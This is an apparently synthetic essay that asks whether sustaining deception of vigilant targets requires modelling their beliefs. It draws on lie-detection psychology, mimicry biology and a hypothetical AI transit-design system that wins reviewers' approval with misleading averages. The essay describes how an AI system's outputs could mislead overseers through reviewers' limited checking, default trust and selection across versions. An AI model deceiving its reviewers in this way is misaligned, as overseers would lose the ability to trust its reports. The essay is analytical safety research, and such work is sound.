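# Epistemic vigilance and whether deceiving wary targets requires tracking what they know

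## The claim to be judged and the terms it needs

Epistemic vigilance is psychologists' term for the mechanisms people use to assess whether a source and its message deserve belief. It makes deception hard to repeat, because someone who has paid for a worthless cure examines the next one more carefully and may warn the neighbours. Some people infer that anyone who keeps fooling wary people must eventually track what those people know and suspect. If so, an AI system with no model of people, meaning no part that predicts human judgement or behaviour, could not deceive them for long.

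A case from AI safety research illustrates the inference. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a hypothetical advanced AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its developers are fairly but not completely confident that it is safe. They test it in a sandbox, a closed environment, first on data from an invented city and then on data from stranger ones, to see how it handles the unfamiliar. The results look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence, and human reviewers then approve or reject them. The reviewers have limited time and information, and can judge only how a design looks to them. A bad design may pass because one that looks good may be easier to produce than a good design.

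Kumar and Garrabrant's story ends before anyone builds the network, so we have to extend it to ask how long a deception lasts. Suppose the city orders a new design every year, each for a different district, and every design begins with the average waiting time, which hides very long waits at the outer stops. The reviewers approve the first design, the line opens, and passengers at the outer stops complain. The next year the reviewers ask for the waiting time at each stop, so the average no longer misleads them. If the designs are to keep misleading the reviewers, something about them must change. The question is what the system must contain for that change to happen.

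### The argument in five premises

Call the person, animal or institution that a deceiver misleads its target. The inference then runs as follows.

1. Targets notice at least some of the occasions on which a deception has cost them something.
2. They learn from what they notice, and respond differently afterwards.
3. A fixed exploit, which is a deceptive signal or tactic that stays the same however the target responds, therefore decays.
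4. Lasting success requires changing the exploit to fit what the target has learned.
5. Such fitting requires tracking what the target knows.

If all five hold, lasting deception of wary targets requires tracking what they know. Kumar and Garrabrant make a weaker claim. They write that a good psychological model of humans makes it much easier to hide activity from people or manipulate them, but both could still be possible without one.

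Some support for the last two premises comes from espionage. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes a "deception circle" associated with J. J. Angleton, a senior and controversial CIA officer. An outside person, typically an enemy agent posing as an informant, feeds false information to the target group. An inside person, usually a mole, reports back on how the group receives and interprets it. The deceiver can then adjust the story to what the group believes or wants to believe. The Council finds the same circle in confidence games and calls it almost irresistible. This evidence for the inference is only suggestive, because it describes how some successful operations worked and leaves open whether others succeeded without an inside person.

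Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims about a given target, and they can be false. For example, a city that builds one line in a generation may never connect its crowded platforms with the forecast that justified the line. Two later steps in the reasoning are also weak.

The word "decays" in premise 3 is ambiguous. A trick's success can fall to nothing, or it can settle at a low level and stay there. Only the first would show that a fixed exploit cannot last. The second is a real possibility because signals can be what biologists call "honest on average". Searcy and Nowicki (2005) explain in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* that a signal meets this standard if it carries enough information, often enough, that the receiver does better on average by assessing it than by ignoring it. Some false signals can therefore persist among the true ones.

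Suppose a target gains *b* by responding to a true signal and loses *c* by responding to a false one, and let *q* be the share of signals that are false. Responding to every signal is better than ignoring them all when (1 − *q*)*b* > *qc*, or equivalently when *q* < *b*/(*b* + *c*). For example, if a city gains 1 unit by approving a good transit design and loses 4 by approving a bad one, reviewers who cannot tell the two apart do best to approve everything while fewer than one design in five is bad. If one in ten is bad, they may know that some designs mislead them and still approve them all, and the deceiver has not had to change anything. Wary reviewers would look for a way to tell good designs from bad, so the frequency at which a trick settles also depends on how much time and effort checking takes.

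The other weak point is the step from fitting to tracking in premise 5. An exploit that fits what the target has learned matches the gaps in the target's defences, but this doesn't show how the match came about. The transit office could produce one by accident. Reviewers reject a design whose flaw they can see, engineers debug the system, and the process repeats until nobody spots the flaws in a new version. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation". They accept that it biases the whole process towards designs that fool the reviewers, even if the system doesn't model people, though they expect the pressure to be weaker than in a system that models its reviewers.

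### What counts as deception

Philosophers often reserve the word "deception" for deliberate attempts to make someone believe something false. That definition would settle much of the question, because nobody can intend to plant a false belief without some idea of what other people believe. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report a version of this point from the psychologists Wimmer and Perner, who noted in 1983 that a deceiver has to treat the other person's wrong belief as a sub-goal in its plan. That seems right for planned deception, but it does not apply to the *Photuris* fireflies that Artiga and Paternotte (2017) describe in *Deception*. The females copy the mating flashes of another kind of firefly and eat the males that respond, surely without thinking about what the males believe.

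The inference is worth judging only if the definition of deception includes what the firefly does. Deception here means producing a false belief or a mistaken response in a target to the deceiver's benefit, whether or not anything intends it. Biologists call this functional deception. Searcy and Nowicki give it three conditions: a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and X is not the case. In the transit office, Y is the design with its flattering average, X is that the design would serve the city well, and the response is approval.

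The requirement of benefit is meant to separate deception from error. An animal that gives an alarm call by mistake also sends its neighbours running, but gains nothing by it. Artiga and Paternotte reject the requirement, holding that deception need not benefit the deceiver or harm the target, and that the deceptive trait need only have the function of causing misinformation. They may be right for a general theory of deception, but it is safer to keep the requirement when asking how long deception lasts, since a trick usually stays in use because it benefits the deceiver.

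What benefits an AI system is less obvious than what benefits a firefly, whose gain biologists can count in offspring. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in the survey *AI Deception*, count any outcome in line with the system's objectives. They also offer three observable signs that separate deception from mere hallucination, the fabricated content that language models produce through lack of knowledge:

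- the false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system;
- it recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time;
- it causes the change in the target's belief and action, as controlled interventions can show.

By these signs, a single flawed transit design that the reviewers miss is an error, but a misleading average that recurs because it wins approval is deception, even if no part of the system represents it as misleading. Their definition differs from that of the biologists Searcy and Nowicki, who compare the target's belief with the facts rather than with the system's own belief. Comparing it with the facts works better for the transit case because that test also applies to a system that holds no view about the quality of its designs.

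Chen and colleagues call deception "sustained" when, over a sequence of signals, the target's beliefs persistently diverge from the truth in a way that serves the signaller. This definition does not require the signals to change. Yet they concede that basic functional accounts capture a first bluff or a case of mimicry better than deception that adapts as the target's beliefs shift. Premises 4 and 5 are about such adaptation. A definition by effects can establish that a target is still being deceived, but it has to be joined to a description of how the deceiver arrives at its next signal.

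### Five grades of deceiver

Deceivers differ in what makes their exploit change, if anything does. Five grades are enough to judge the inference.

| Grade | What changes the exploit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed signal | Nothing | A butterfly's wingtips look like the head of one of its predators, all its life |
| Change by selection | The survival of variants that work, over generations or software versions | Engineers keep revising a transit system until reviewers see no flaw in its designs |
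| Change driven by the target's last response | The target's latest reaction | A hog-nosed snake acts like a venomous one, and plays dead if that fails |
| Keeping a record | A history of what the target has seen and done | A dog limps near people because limping has earned it petting before |
| Belief tracking | A representation of what the target knows or suspects | A swindler hears that a client has read about fake invoices, and offers a fake investment |

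The butterfly and the dog come from Courtland (2015), in *Detecting Animal Deception*, and the snake from Artiga and Paternotte. Courtland took his examples from the psychologist Robert Mitchell, who in 1986 sorted animal deception into four levels: an appearance or act that never varies in the animal's lifetime, a programmed act set off by another animal's behaviour, an act the deceiver has learned from its results, and an act the deceiver plans with the intention to deceive. The five grades follow Mitchell's levels with two changes. Mitchell put the unvarying appearance and its slow alteration over generations in one level, but they are separate grades here because a lineage can go on deceiving after all its original tricks have failed, which no single butterfly can do. Mitchell's top level also requires intention, while belief tracking requires only that the deceiver represent what the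 target knows or suspects and use that representation to choose moves in new situations.

The most important distinction for premise 5 is between keeping a record and tracking beliefs, and it can be very hard to see from outside. Courtland describes a primate that gets attacked whenever it tries to mate in a rival's sight. Eventually it mates only when the rival is away or a rock blocks the view. A history of attacks, sorted by whether the rival was in view, would be enough to produce this behaviour, though an observer could easily credit the primate with knowing what the rival knows. On Courtland's account, such a learner needs no beliefs about anyone's beliefs and treats the rival as a complicated object that it can get results from.

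Engineers have deliberately worked towards the top grade. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) presents an algorithm that selects a robot's deceptive actions using the robot's model of the individual it is trying to deceive, and reports experiments in simulation and on robots. Whether such a robot tracks beliefs in the full sense depends on what the model contains. If the model contains only the individual's habits, the robot may only be keeping a good record of those habits.

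Having a model of people is also broader than tracking their beliefs. Any system that tracks people's beliefs in order to choose its moves has a model of people, since it predicts how they will judge or act. But a component that predicts approval from past approvals is also a model of people, even if it represents nobody's beliefs, and many ways of keeping a record would count as one too. So designers who leave out every model of people leave out more than belief tracking. Even if Premise 5 is false as it stands, the conclusion about AI could still hold on the weaker premise that fitting an exploit to people requires some prediction of how they respond. A system without any such prediction could still send a fixed signal, change under selection from version to version, or follow simple rules that react to the last answer or tally earlier ones.

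### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Belief tracking draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. The classic test is the false-belief task, introduced by Wimmer and Perner. In the story that *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* retells, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the green cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is out playing. The experimenter then asks a child where Maxi will look. A child who answers from its own knowledge names the new place, while one who names the green cupboard has predicted Maxi's behaviour from a belief the child knows to be false. According to *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, a large body of evidence shows that children have this ability by about the age of four.

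Passing the task does not quite prove belief tracking. A child might pass by noting only what Maxi has and has not seen, which is closer to keeping a record than to tracking a belief. For language models, the stories may also have been in the training data. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Ullman, in 2023, changed such stories so that the false belief disappeared, for instance by making a mislabelled bag transparent. GPT-3.5, a language model of that period, solved the original versions but often failed on the altered ones. Pi and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of these errors came from a failure to infer that people can see into a transparent bag, and that stating this explicitly removed many of them. Both sides were trying to find out whether an answer came from a representation of belief or from a familiar pattern. Only unfamiliar situations can distinguish the two, so the definition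 of belief tracking includes success in them.

### The order of the checks

To judge the inference for a given deceiver and target, it helps to first estimate how wary the target is. Premise 1 does not hold for an office that never compares forecasts with results, so the rest of the argument does not apply to it. If the target is wary, the next step is to estimate the exploit lifetime, the time from a trick's first use until the target no longer falls for it. Mimicry, with predators that learn, is a natural example of this calculation.

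The report then covers ways to get past vigilance without tracking what the target knows. A deceiver's tricks may change without the deceiver understanding anything, and the report examines parasitic cuckoos and food-stealing drongos for this. A deceiver may also avoid wary targets and deal with the credulous, as senders of spam and phishing messages may do. Or general signs of trustworthiness may be enough, whatever the particular target suspects. Where none of these is possible, one has to use the theory of reputation in repeated games to find the point at which the target's belief must guide the deceiver's next move.

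The next question is what test would show that a deceiver represents what its target knows, and whether AI agents that play games of deception pass such a test. Even if the answer is clear, we still need to ask which side adapts faster and how much harm a deception can do before it collapses. For example, if reviewers are deceived into approving a rail tunnel in the wrong place, the tunnel will still be there long after they understand how they were deceived.

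The last question is what AI developers would prevent by leaving a model of people out of a system. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that approval is better evidence of a good design when the system behind it does not model the people who approve. They also list reasons why such a system would be hard to build or use. One is that a transit network is for people, so even stating the task reveals something about them. If the inference holds, a city office that uses such a system can expect any deception to be short-lived and can time its checks to the exploit lifetime. If it fails, the office could relax its checks and still face a fixed trick that has settled at a rate of one design in ten, or a series of new versions shaped by its own rejections.

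## Estimating how wary people are

The inference holds only if targets notice that they have lost something through a deception and respond differently afterwards. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how far people do this, though much of their disagreement is about the narrower ability to spot a lie as someone tells it. People are bad at that, but they do much better when they can check a statement against outside evidence, which often arrives only later. Someone who plans to repeat a trick is therefore more at risk from later discovery than from initial suspicion.

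### The theory of epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) start their theory from a difference between what speakers and hearers want. Hearers want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect on the hearer and do best with whatever message produces it, true or false. Honest mistakes matter less. Other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't, so we might benefit from relying even blindly on their competence. Relying blindly on their honesty is riskier because their interests rarely match ours exactly.

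People everywhere go on talking and listening to each other, which Sperber and colleagues take as a sign that hearers can adjust their trust well enough to make communication worthwhile on average. If hearers believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it suited them. If they lied often enough, hearers would lose more than they gained by listening and would stop, and speakers would then have no reason to talk.

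A listener can check the source of a message or its content. A reliable source is competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. For example, someone may trust Joan about Japanese prints, but trust her less when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker.

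Checking a message's content takes little extra effort, because understanding the message already brings related beliefs to mind and exposes any contradiction with them. The hearer can then reject the message, as most of us would if a drunk in the street reported a white elephant around the corner. She can also correct her own belief, as when a man she took to be in his early twenties says he is 29. If she is confident of both the source and her belief, she has to work out which to give up. The check is weak when the hearer knows little about the subject. The transit system's average waiting time passes because it is accurate and contradicts nothing the reviewers believe about a district they hardly know.

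People can be vigilant in this sense and still believe most of what they hear. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also casually watch where they are going, and more closely when somebody staggers. The trust is reasonable because everyone is doing the same. On this view, people who seem trusting may still be wary, so an observer who sees only that they believe most messages can't tell how they would react to a bad one.

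### Whether belief comes before checking

Older research suggests that people accept a statement before they check it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, took this idea from the philosopher Spinoza, who held that understanding a statement includes accepting it and that rejecting it takes a further step. If so, interrupting people before they take that step should leave them believing false statements without making them doubt true ones.

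In one experiment, 35 students who had been told they would learn Hopi words saw 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi noun was nonsense. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the true sentences without the interruption and 58% with it. For the false sentences, the figure fell from 55% to 35%. Spinoza's idea predicts this asymmetry, though each student saw only two false sentences with an interruption.

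Sperber and colleagues object that the students had no reason to spend effort on learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, because nothing follows from it. They contrast this with learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false, which is informative. They cite Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), who used statements whose falsity was informative in a design otherwise similar to Gilbert's and found no automatic acceptance. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook more false ones for true than true ones for false. When the statements were implausible, they mistook more true ones for false.

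But irrelevance can't be the whole explanation, because false information can also affect serious decisions. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, gave people false information about a criminal defendant while a second task occupied them, and it affected the prison sentences they chose. Participants probably had no earlier beliefs about either the defendant or the twyrin to compare with what they read. The evidence on both sides fits the modest conclusion that people check content when they know something about the subject and have time to think. A hurried reviewer reading passenger forecasts for a district she has never visited lacks both the knowledge and the time.

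### Whether vigilance is accurate

Even people who check all the time may check badly. Sperber and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces, some for only 100 milliseconds and others with no time limit, and asked how trustworthy each person was. The hurried and unhurried judgements correlated at 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.69 for attractiveness. People evidently look for signs of trustworthiness very early. But the study did not measure whether the people in the photographs deserved trust, so the two judgements could agree and both be wrong. The philosopher Shieber raises this problem more generally in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, where he accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably follows the truth.

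*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies of wariness in children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds trusted a puppet they knew to be kind over a mean one. In the second, the experimenters described a puppet as a big liar. Three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over concluded the opposite of what it said. In the third, the children heard only that a mean puppet did not want them to find a sweet, and had to infer that it would mislead them. This ability emerged at around four and improved over the next two years.

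Michaelian points out in *The Evolution of Testimony* that the experimenters had told the children beforehand whom to distrust, so the studies do not show that children can pick out a liar unaided. The criticism is fair, but the children's ability to act on a warning is still important for judging how long a trick lasts, because a four-year-old who has been warned can avoid a trick that fooled someone else.

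The largest body of evidence on adults comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would usually give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Part of the reason is that liars show few signs of lying. Michaelian reports a review of 46 studies that tested whether liars avoid eye contact, as most people around the world believe. Five found that liars looked away more than truth-tellers, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship.

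These percentages are less useful than they may look. Suppose transit reviewers judged designs as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's participants judged statements, and 10 in every 100 designs were bad. The reviewers would suspect about 5 of the 10 bad designs and about 35 of the 90 good ones, so only about 12% of the 40 designs they suspected would be bad. In the earlier example, approving a design was the better choice as long as fewer than one in five was bad, so the reviewers would do best to approve even the designs they suspected.

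### Trusting by default

The communication researcher Levine developed truth-default theory, which holds that most people tell the truth most of the time, that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, and that hearers therefore believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. A trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, or a warning from a third person. This default usually serves people well, but it leaves them open to occasional deception. Levine calls the share of messages that people judge honest their truth bias, and in his research it is always more than half.

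Levine also explains the odd figure of 54%, and Michaelian retells his explanation using a true-or-false test. If every student scores about 55 out of 100, perhaps each has learned a tenth of the material and guesses the rest. Or perhaps everyone knew the answers to ten easy questions and guessed on ninety hard ones. Levine thinks lie detection resembles the second test, in that a few liars are easy for almost everyone to spot and judges can only guess about the rest. This fits the finding that liars vary much more in how easily they give themselves away than judges vary in skill. If he is right, the 54% mostly reflects which liars happened to be in the experiments, and people may do worse against a deceiver that has no nervousness to give it away.

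Chris Street's rival account treats the truth bias as a sensible guess. On his view, when people have no telling evidence about a particular statement, they rely on what they know about statements in general, most of which are honest. The two theories predict much the same behaviour in an honest environment, but their predictions could differ where lies become common. Street's theory implies that people would become less trusting once they knew how common lies were, while Levine's seems to require a trigger on each occasion. Most laboratory experiments complicate matters because exactly half the statements in them are lies, far more than people meet in ordinary life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with that problem in mind.

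### What keeps speakers honest

If hearers are so poor at catching lies, something else may explain why communication still works. Michaelian argues that it is mainly that lying is difficult, unpleasant and risky for the liar. A liar has to invent a consistent story, watch his own behaviour and the hearer's, and suppress the truth, which comes to mind automatically. Most people have also learned a norm against lying and feel bad when they break it, and those who get caught lose their reputation. These deterrents make lies rare, and while lies are rare, hearers do better to believe people by default than to monitor them constantly. Vigilance then contributes only a little, when unusual behaviour puts a hearer on guard.

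Dan Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that hearers' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. If so, a low rate of lying is not evidence that vigilance has little effect, just as a low rate of burglary is not evidence that locks have little effect.

Sperber and Michaelian disagree less than they seem to. Michaelian accepts that hearers often discover a lie afterwards, from physical evidence or from other people, and that the prospect of punishment helps to keep speakers honest. He doesn't call this vigilance because he reserves the word for catching lies in real time. He seems right that hearers seldom check during the conversation, but Sperber also seems right that reputation could not deter anyone if hearers never checked at all.

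If the effort and shame he describes do much to deter people from lying, then people have learned how much to trust in an environment where most speakers find lying hard and shameful. A transit system that produces a flattering average has no truth to suppress and feels no shame, so reviewers who give it their usual trust are relying on a safeguard that is absent.

### Finding out afterwards

In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and how they had detected it. Most had found out hours, weeks or months later, from other people, physical evidence, a confession, or a conflict with something they knew. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, describe that study and the ones that followed. Across four of them, 82% of the clues that people reported came from such information and 17% from the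 liar's behaviour, although one later study did not find the difference. In their own research, participants filled in an online survey for ten weeks, each time they thought they had caught a lie. They discovered many of the lies without having suspected anything.

All of these studies count only the lies that people discovered, or believed they had discovered. They show how people detect lies, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they leave out the lies that nobody discovered.

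Experiments can measure how much outside information helps people detect lies, because the experimenter knows who lied. Sánchez and colleagues report eight experiments in which people who could only watch the speaker were right 57% of the time, while people who also knew something about the context were right 75% of the time. In another experiment, people who only watched were right 51% of the time, and those who also knew what each speaker stood to gain by lying were right 76% of the time. People who knew the incentives but did not see the speaker were right 97% of the time. The incentives must have made the answer almost obvious in that case, but watching the speaker made people worse at using them.

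Shieber cites evidence that people's accuracy at detecting lies stays low regardless of the setting or how motivated the liar is, and concludes that the laboratory setting doesn't explain the low accuracy. Sánchez and colleagues think we can learn little about everyday life from laboratory results. Both can be right, because moving an experiment out of the laboratory changes little if the judges still have only the speaker's behaviour to go on.

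An animal can learn from a deception it has discovered without having an idea of lying. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on an individual's alarm calls after it has given a series of false ones, and Sperber and colleagues suspect that the monkeys simply come to treat its calls as noise. People can also ask what misled them and look for it elsewhere.

Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the 2010 paper, makes the most optimistic case based on this broader idea of vigilance. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that mechanisms of "open vigilance" lead people to reject messages that clash with what they already believe, contrary to the view that people are natural conformists who follow prestigious leaders. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book on the subject, highlights the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi's finding that the most trusting participants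 in his experiments were also the best at judging whom to trust. One explanation is that trusting people get more practice, since someone who never trusts anybody never finds out when it would have been safe. The causation may also run the other way, since trusting others is less risky for good judges of character.

Mercier's case against the claim that people will believe anything is convincing. It is less reassuring about messages that agree with what the audience already thinks, which are the kind a deceiver would choose.

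### How to make the estimate

It is best to start with what a target could notice during the deception, and to expect little unless the target has independent evidence. The rest of the estimate covers what happens later and depends on four questions about feedback.

1. **Does the loss become visible?** Passengers at the outer stops feel the long waits. Nobody feels the absence of a better route that the design left out.
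2. **How soon, compared with the next use of the trick?** If a new design arrives every year and the first complaints come after six months, the reviewers can use them at once.
3. **Can the target trace the loss to its cause?** The office must connect the complaints with the average. If it blames the bus drivers, it learns the wrong lesson. People also often forget who told them something, Michaelian notes, so they may discover that a claim was false and still trust its source.
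4. **Do targets tell one another?** If twenty cities buy designs from the same system and keep their troubles to themselves, a trick that each city learns from after one loss can still work twenty times.

This kind of silence is common enough to be worth checking for. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) note that accusing someone of lying can damage the accuser's reputation, especially if the accusation is wrong, and that proving a lie often takes time and outside evidence. An official who approved a bad line has another reason to stay silent.

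Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging other people, so it is a weak guide to how people adjust their trust in an AI system after it makes a mistake. An office can measure this itself by comparing what its reviewers approve, and what extra data they request, before and after a known failure. A general fall in approvals would mean that the reviewers had become more suspicious without getting better at telling good designs from bad. If they instead started rejecting designs with the same flaw but kept approving sound ones, they would have learned to spot the flaw, and the same trick would stop working on them.

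The most common mistake in estimating how wary people are is to assume that people who are bad at detecting lies cannot learn. An analyst who reads that people recognise only 47% of lies might conclude that the flattering average will fool the transit office every year for ten years. In the story, passengers complained within a year and the reviewers asked for the waiting time at each stop. That request defeats the trick from the second design onwards, even though the reviewers are no better at sensing deceit. The office therefore made one bad approval instead of the ten the analyst predicted.

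Now suppose that each line takes twelve years to build. All ten designs go through before the first passenger boards, as the analyst forecast, but because of the delay rather than the 47%. The cause affects what the office should do, since a course in spotting liars would not shorten the delay, while running buses along the proposed route for a few months could bring the complaints a decade sooner.

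## Calculating how long a fixed trick lasts: mimicry and predators that learn

The transit reviewers learned about the flattering average from one bad line. To see whether fixed tricks usually fail that fast, we can look at animals that carry a deceptive signal they cannot change and live among predators that learn. In 1862 the naturalist Henry Bates proposed that some harmless animals escape attack because they look like dangerous or distasteful ones, which biologists now call Batesian mimicry. For example, many hoverflies have the black and yellow bands of a wasp but no sting. The scarlet kingsnake of the southeastern United States has no venom, but its red, yellow and black rings resemble those of the deadly eastern coral snake. The wasp and the coral snake are the imitated species, and the predators are the targets.

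Such mimics are common, which would be unlikely if learning always made a fixed trick useless. A short calculation helps to explain why there are so many.

### When an attack pays

Suppose a predator meets animals that all have the same warning colours, and it can't tell the harmless ones from the dangerous ones. Let *m* be the share that is harmless. The predator gains *b* by attacking a harmless animal, loses *c* by attacking a dangerous one, and gains nothing by walking away. An attack is then worth, on average,

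*mb* − (1 − *m*)*c*,

which is positive when *m* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If a bad meal harms the predator as much as a good one benefits it (*c* = *b*), the threshold is 0.5, and the predator should attack as soon as the harmless animals outnumber the dangerous ones. If the harm is nine times the benefit (*c* = 9*b*), the threshold is 0.9, and the predator should leave all of them alone until there are more than nine harmless animals for every dangerous one.

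While *m* is below the threshold, predators avoid the mimics, which survive better than their plain-coloured relatives and become more common. Above the threshold, predators attack, and bright colours only make the mimics easier to find, so they become rarer again. This is frequency dependence, in which a signal's benefit depends on how common the signal is. The rule therefore predicts a limit on how common the trick can become rather than its disappearance. *m* reaches 1, which is above every threshold, only if the dangerous animals vanish, and the trick should then fail completely.

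Real populations can stay well below the ceiling because other things also limit how common a colour becomes. In *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022) followed harmless turtle-headed sea snakes near Nouméa in New Caledonia for 18 years. About 80% of the snakes were black, and around 10% had black and white bands like those of venomous species in the same bays. The rest had grey bands that darkened with age. These shares did not change significantly during the study, and when one colour had been unusually common, fewer new snakes of that colour joined the population the next year.

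Mimicry could explain this pattern, but so could random fluctuation around a fixed average, since the share would still tend to fall after an unusually high year. Shine and colleagues also found no difference in annual survival between the colours, although they think most of the selection acts on newborn snakes. Their survey is better evidence that a minority of mimics can persist than of what keeps the minority at that size.

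### Testing the rule on birds and snakes

Jane Brower tested the effect of frequency directly in 1960. She fed starlings mealworms marked with coloured bands, made some of the mealworms bitter with quinine, and varied the proportions. The birds refused about 80% of the harmless mealworms when these made up 10, 30 or 60% of the banded ones, but only 17% when they made up 90%.

If the starlings were following the attack rule, their threshold lay somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, so the harm from a bitter mealworm was between 1.5 and 9 times the benefit of a good one, which is plausible for a foul taste. But when 90% of the mealworms were mimics, a bird met a bitter one only once in ten tries, and it may have had too few bad experiences to learn from. We can't tell from the experiment whether a bird attacked because it had worked out that the odds were good or because it had hardly noticed the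 danger, though the mimics get eaten either way.

Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström (1997), in *Imperfect Batesian mimicry*, presented great tits with distasteful prey and mimics that only partly resembled them, varying how common the distasteful prey were and how bad they tasted. The mimics did better when the distasteful prey were common. The effect of taste was less clear. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, report that the worse-tasting prey survived better themselves, but that the benefit to their mimics, though in the predicted direction, was not statistically significant.

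The best-known field test, by David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig, dates from 2001. According to UT Austin, they and their assistants put about 1,200 plasticine snakes at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, some inside the range of coral snakes and some outside it. Each site had ringed replicas, replicas with the same bright colours in lengthwise stripes, and plain brown ones. The researchers included the striped replicas to test whether predators avoided bright colours in general. Karin Pfennig then counted the tooth marks without knowing where each replica had been.

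Predators that ignored the patterns would have made a third of their attacks on the ringed replicas. In Arizona, the actual share was about 13% where coral snakes lived and about 50% where they did not, according to Endeavors, a magazine of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In North Carolina, outside the coral snakes' range, it was 65%. On one Arizona mountain, predators behaved differently at sites no more than about three miles apart. Whether the same fixed signal protected a snake or attracted attacks therefore depended on location.

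These predators had probably not learned from experience, because the first bite from a coral snake can kill a predator. More likely, animals that attacked coral snakes left fewer offspring, and the survivors' descendants avoided the pattern from birth. In that case the predator population adapts rather than any single predator, so we have to measure the exploit lifetime in generations rather than meals.

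### How good a fake has to be

The attack rule assumes that the predator cannot tell the two kinds of animal apart. But many mimics are so crude that people can see the difference at a glance, so predators either see less well than we do or have reasons not to act on what they see.

Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, tested the eyesight of wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge. They scanned real flies and wasps, and printed coloured plastic insects that were 25, 50 or 75% of the way from fly to wasp. The birds searched for mealworms in small dishes with a printed insect on each lid. During three weeks of training, dishes with a fly held a mealworm and dishes with a wasp held nothing. The researchers then added the in-between insects, all with a mealworm underneath. After about ten days, the birds opened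 the wasp dishes later than all the others, including those with 75% wasp insects. To a human eye, the best of these imitations look more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does.

So great tits can learn to detect fakes that are more convincing than the mimics in nature. But a bird that made a mistake in this experiment lost only a moment at an empty dish, and it could compare the insects side by side. In the wild, wasps sting, and a hoverfly in flight may be gone before the bird has looked properly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a bird that avoids a crude mimic may lack the motivation to tell the difference rather than the ability.

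Pike and Burman found that harsher penalties have the same effect on people. Thirty staff and students at the University of Lincoln played a computer game in which they won points by "attacking" harmless patterns and lost points by attacking dangerous ones. Attacking a dangerous pattern also gave some players a mild electric shock from a wristband and gave the others a vibration. Both groups were about equally good at avoiding the dangerous patterns, but the players who risked a shock also avoided harmless patterns that looked less like the dangerous ones, so cruder fakes fooled them. They could presumably see as well as the other group but demanded more certainty before they attacked.

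The number of dangerous animals should matter in the same way, and *Mimicry on the edge* (Harper and Pfennig, 2007) tested this with more plasticine snakes. Museum specimens and published records gave an average of 2.61 coral snakes for every scarlet kingsnake in Florida counties, but only 0.43 in North Carolina. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that about 28% of ringed snakes were harmless in Florida and 70% in North Carolina. In North Carolina, replicas with accurate proportions of red and black received only 12.5% of the attacks, while inaccurate ones received 41%, no fewer than expected by chance. In Florida, predators attacked the two kinds equally often, but they attacked only nine of the 300 replicas, too few for a firm conclusion.

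The North Carolina figure also helps answer an old objection. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016) note in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes* that coral snake mimicry has stayed controversial partly because the snakes' numbers and ranges seemed to conflict with the theory. But mimics that outnumber the species they imitate are a problem only if *c* is no larger than *b*, and the threshold is close to 1 for a predator that might die of its mistake.

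A fake can also have an obvious flaw that no target ever uses. Coral snakes have red rings next to yellow ones, while scarlet kingsnakes have red next to black, and people in the region learn the difference with a rhyme. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2010), in *Predator Cognition Permits Imperfect Coral Snake Mimicry*, set out replicas with each snake's ring order, all with the right proportions of red and black. Predators attacked both kinds about equally often, but they attacked replicas with the wrong proportions more. Ring order is a reliable way to identify the safe snake, but the predators either couldn't see it or didn't take the time.

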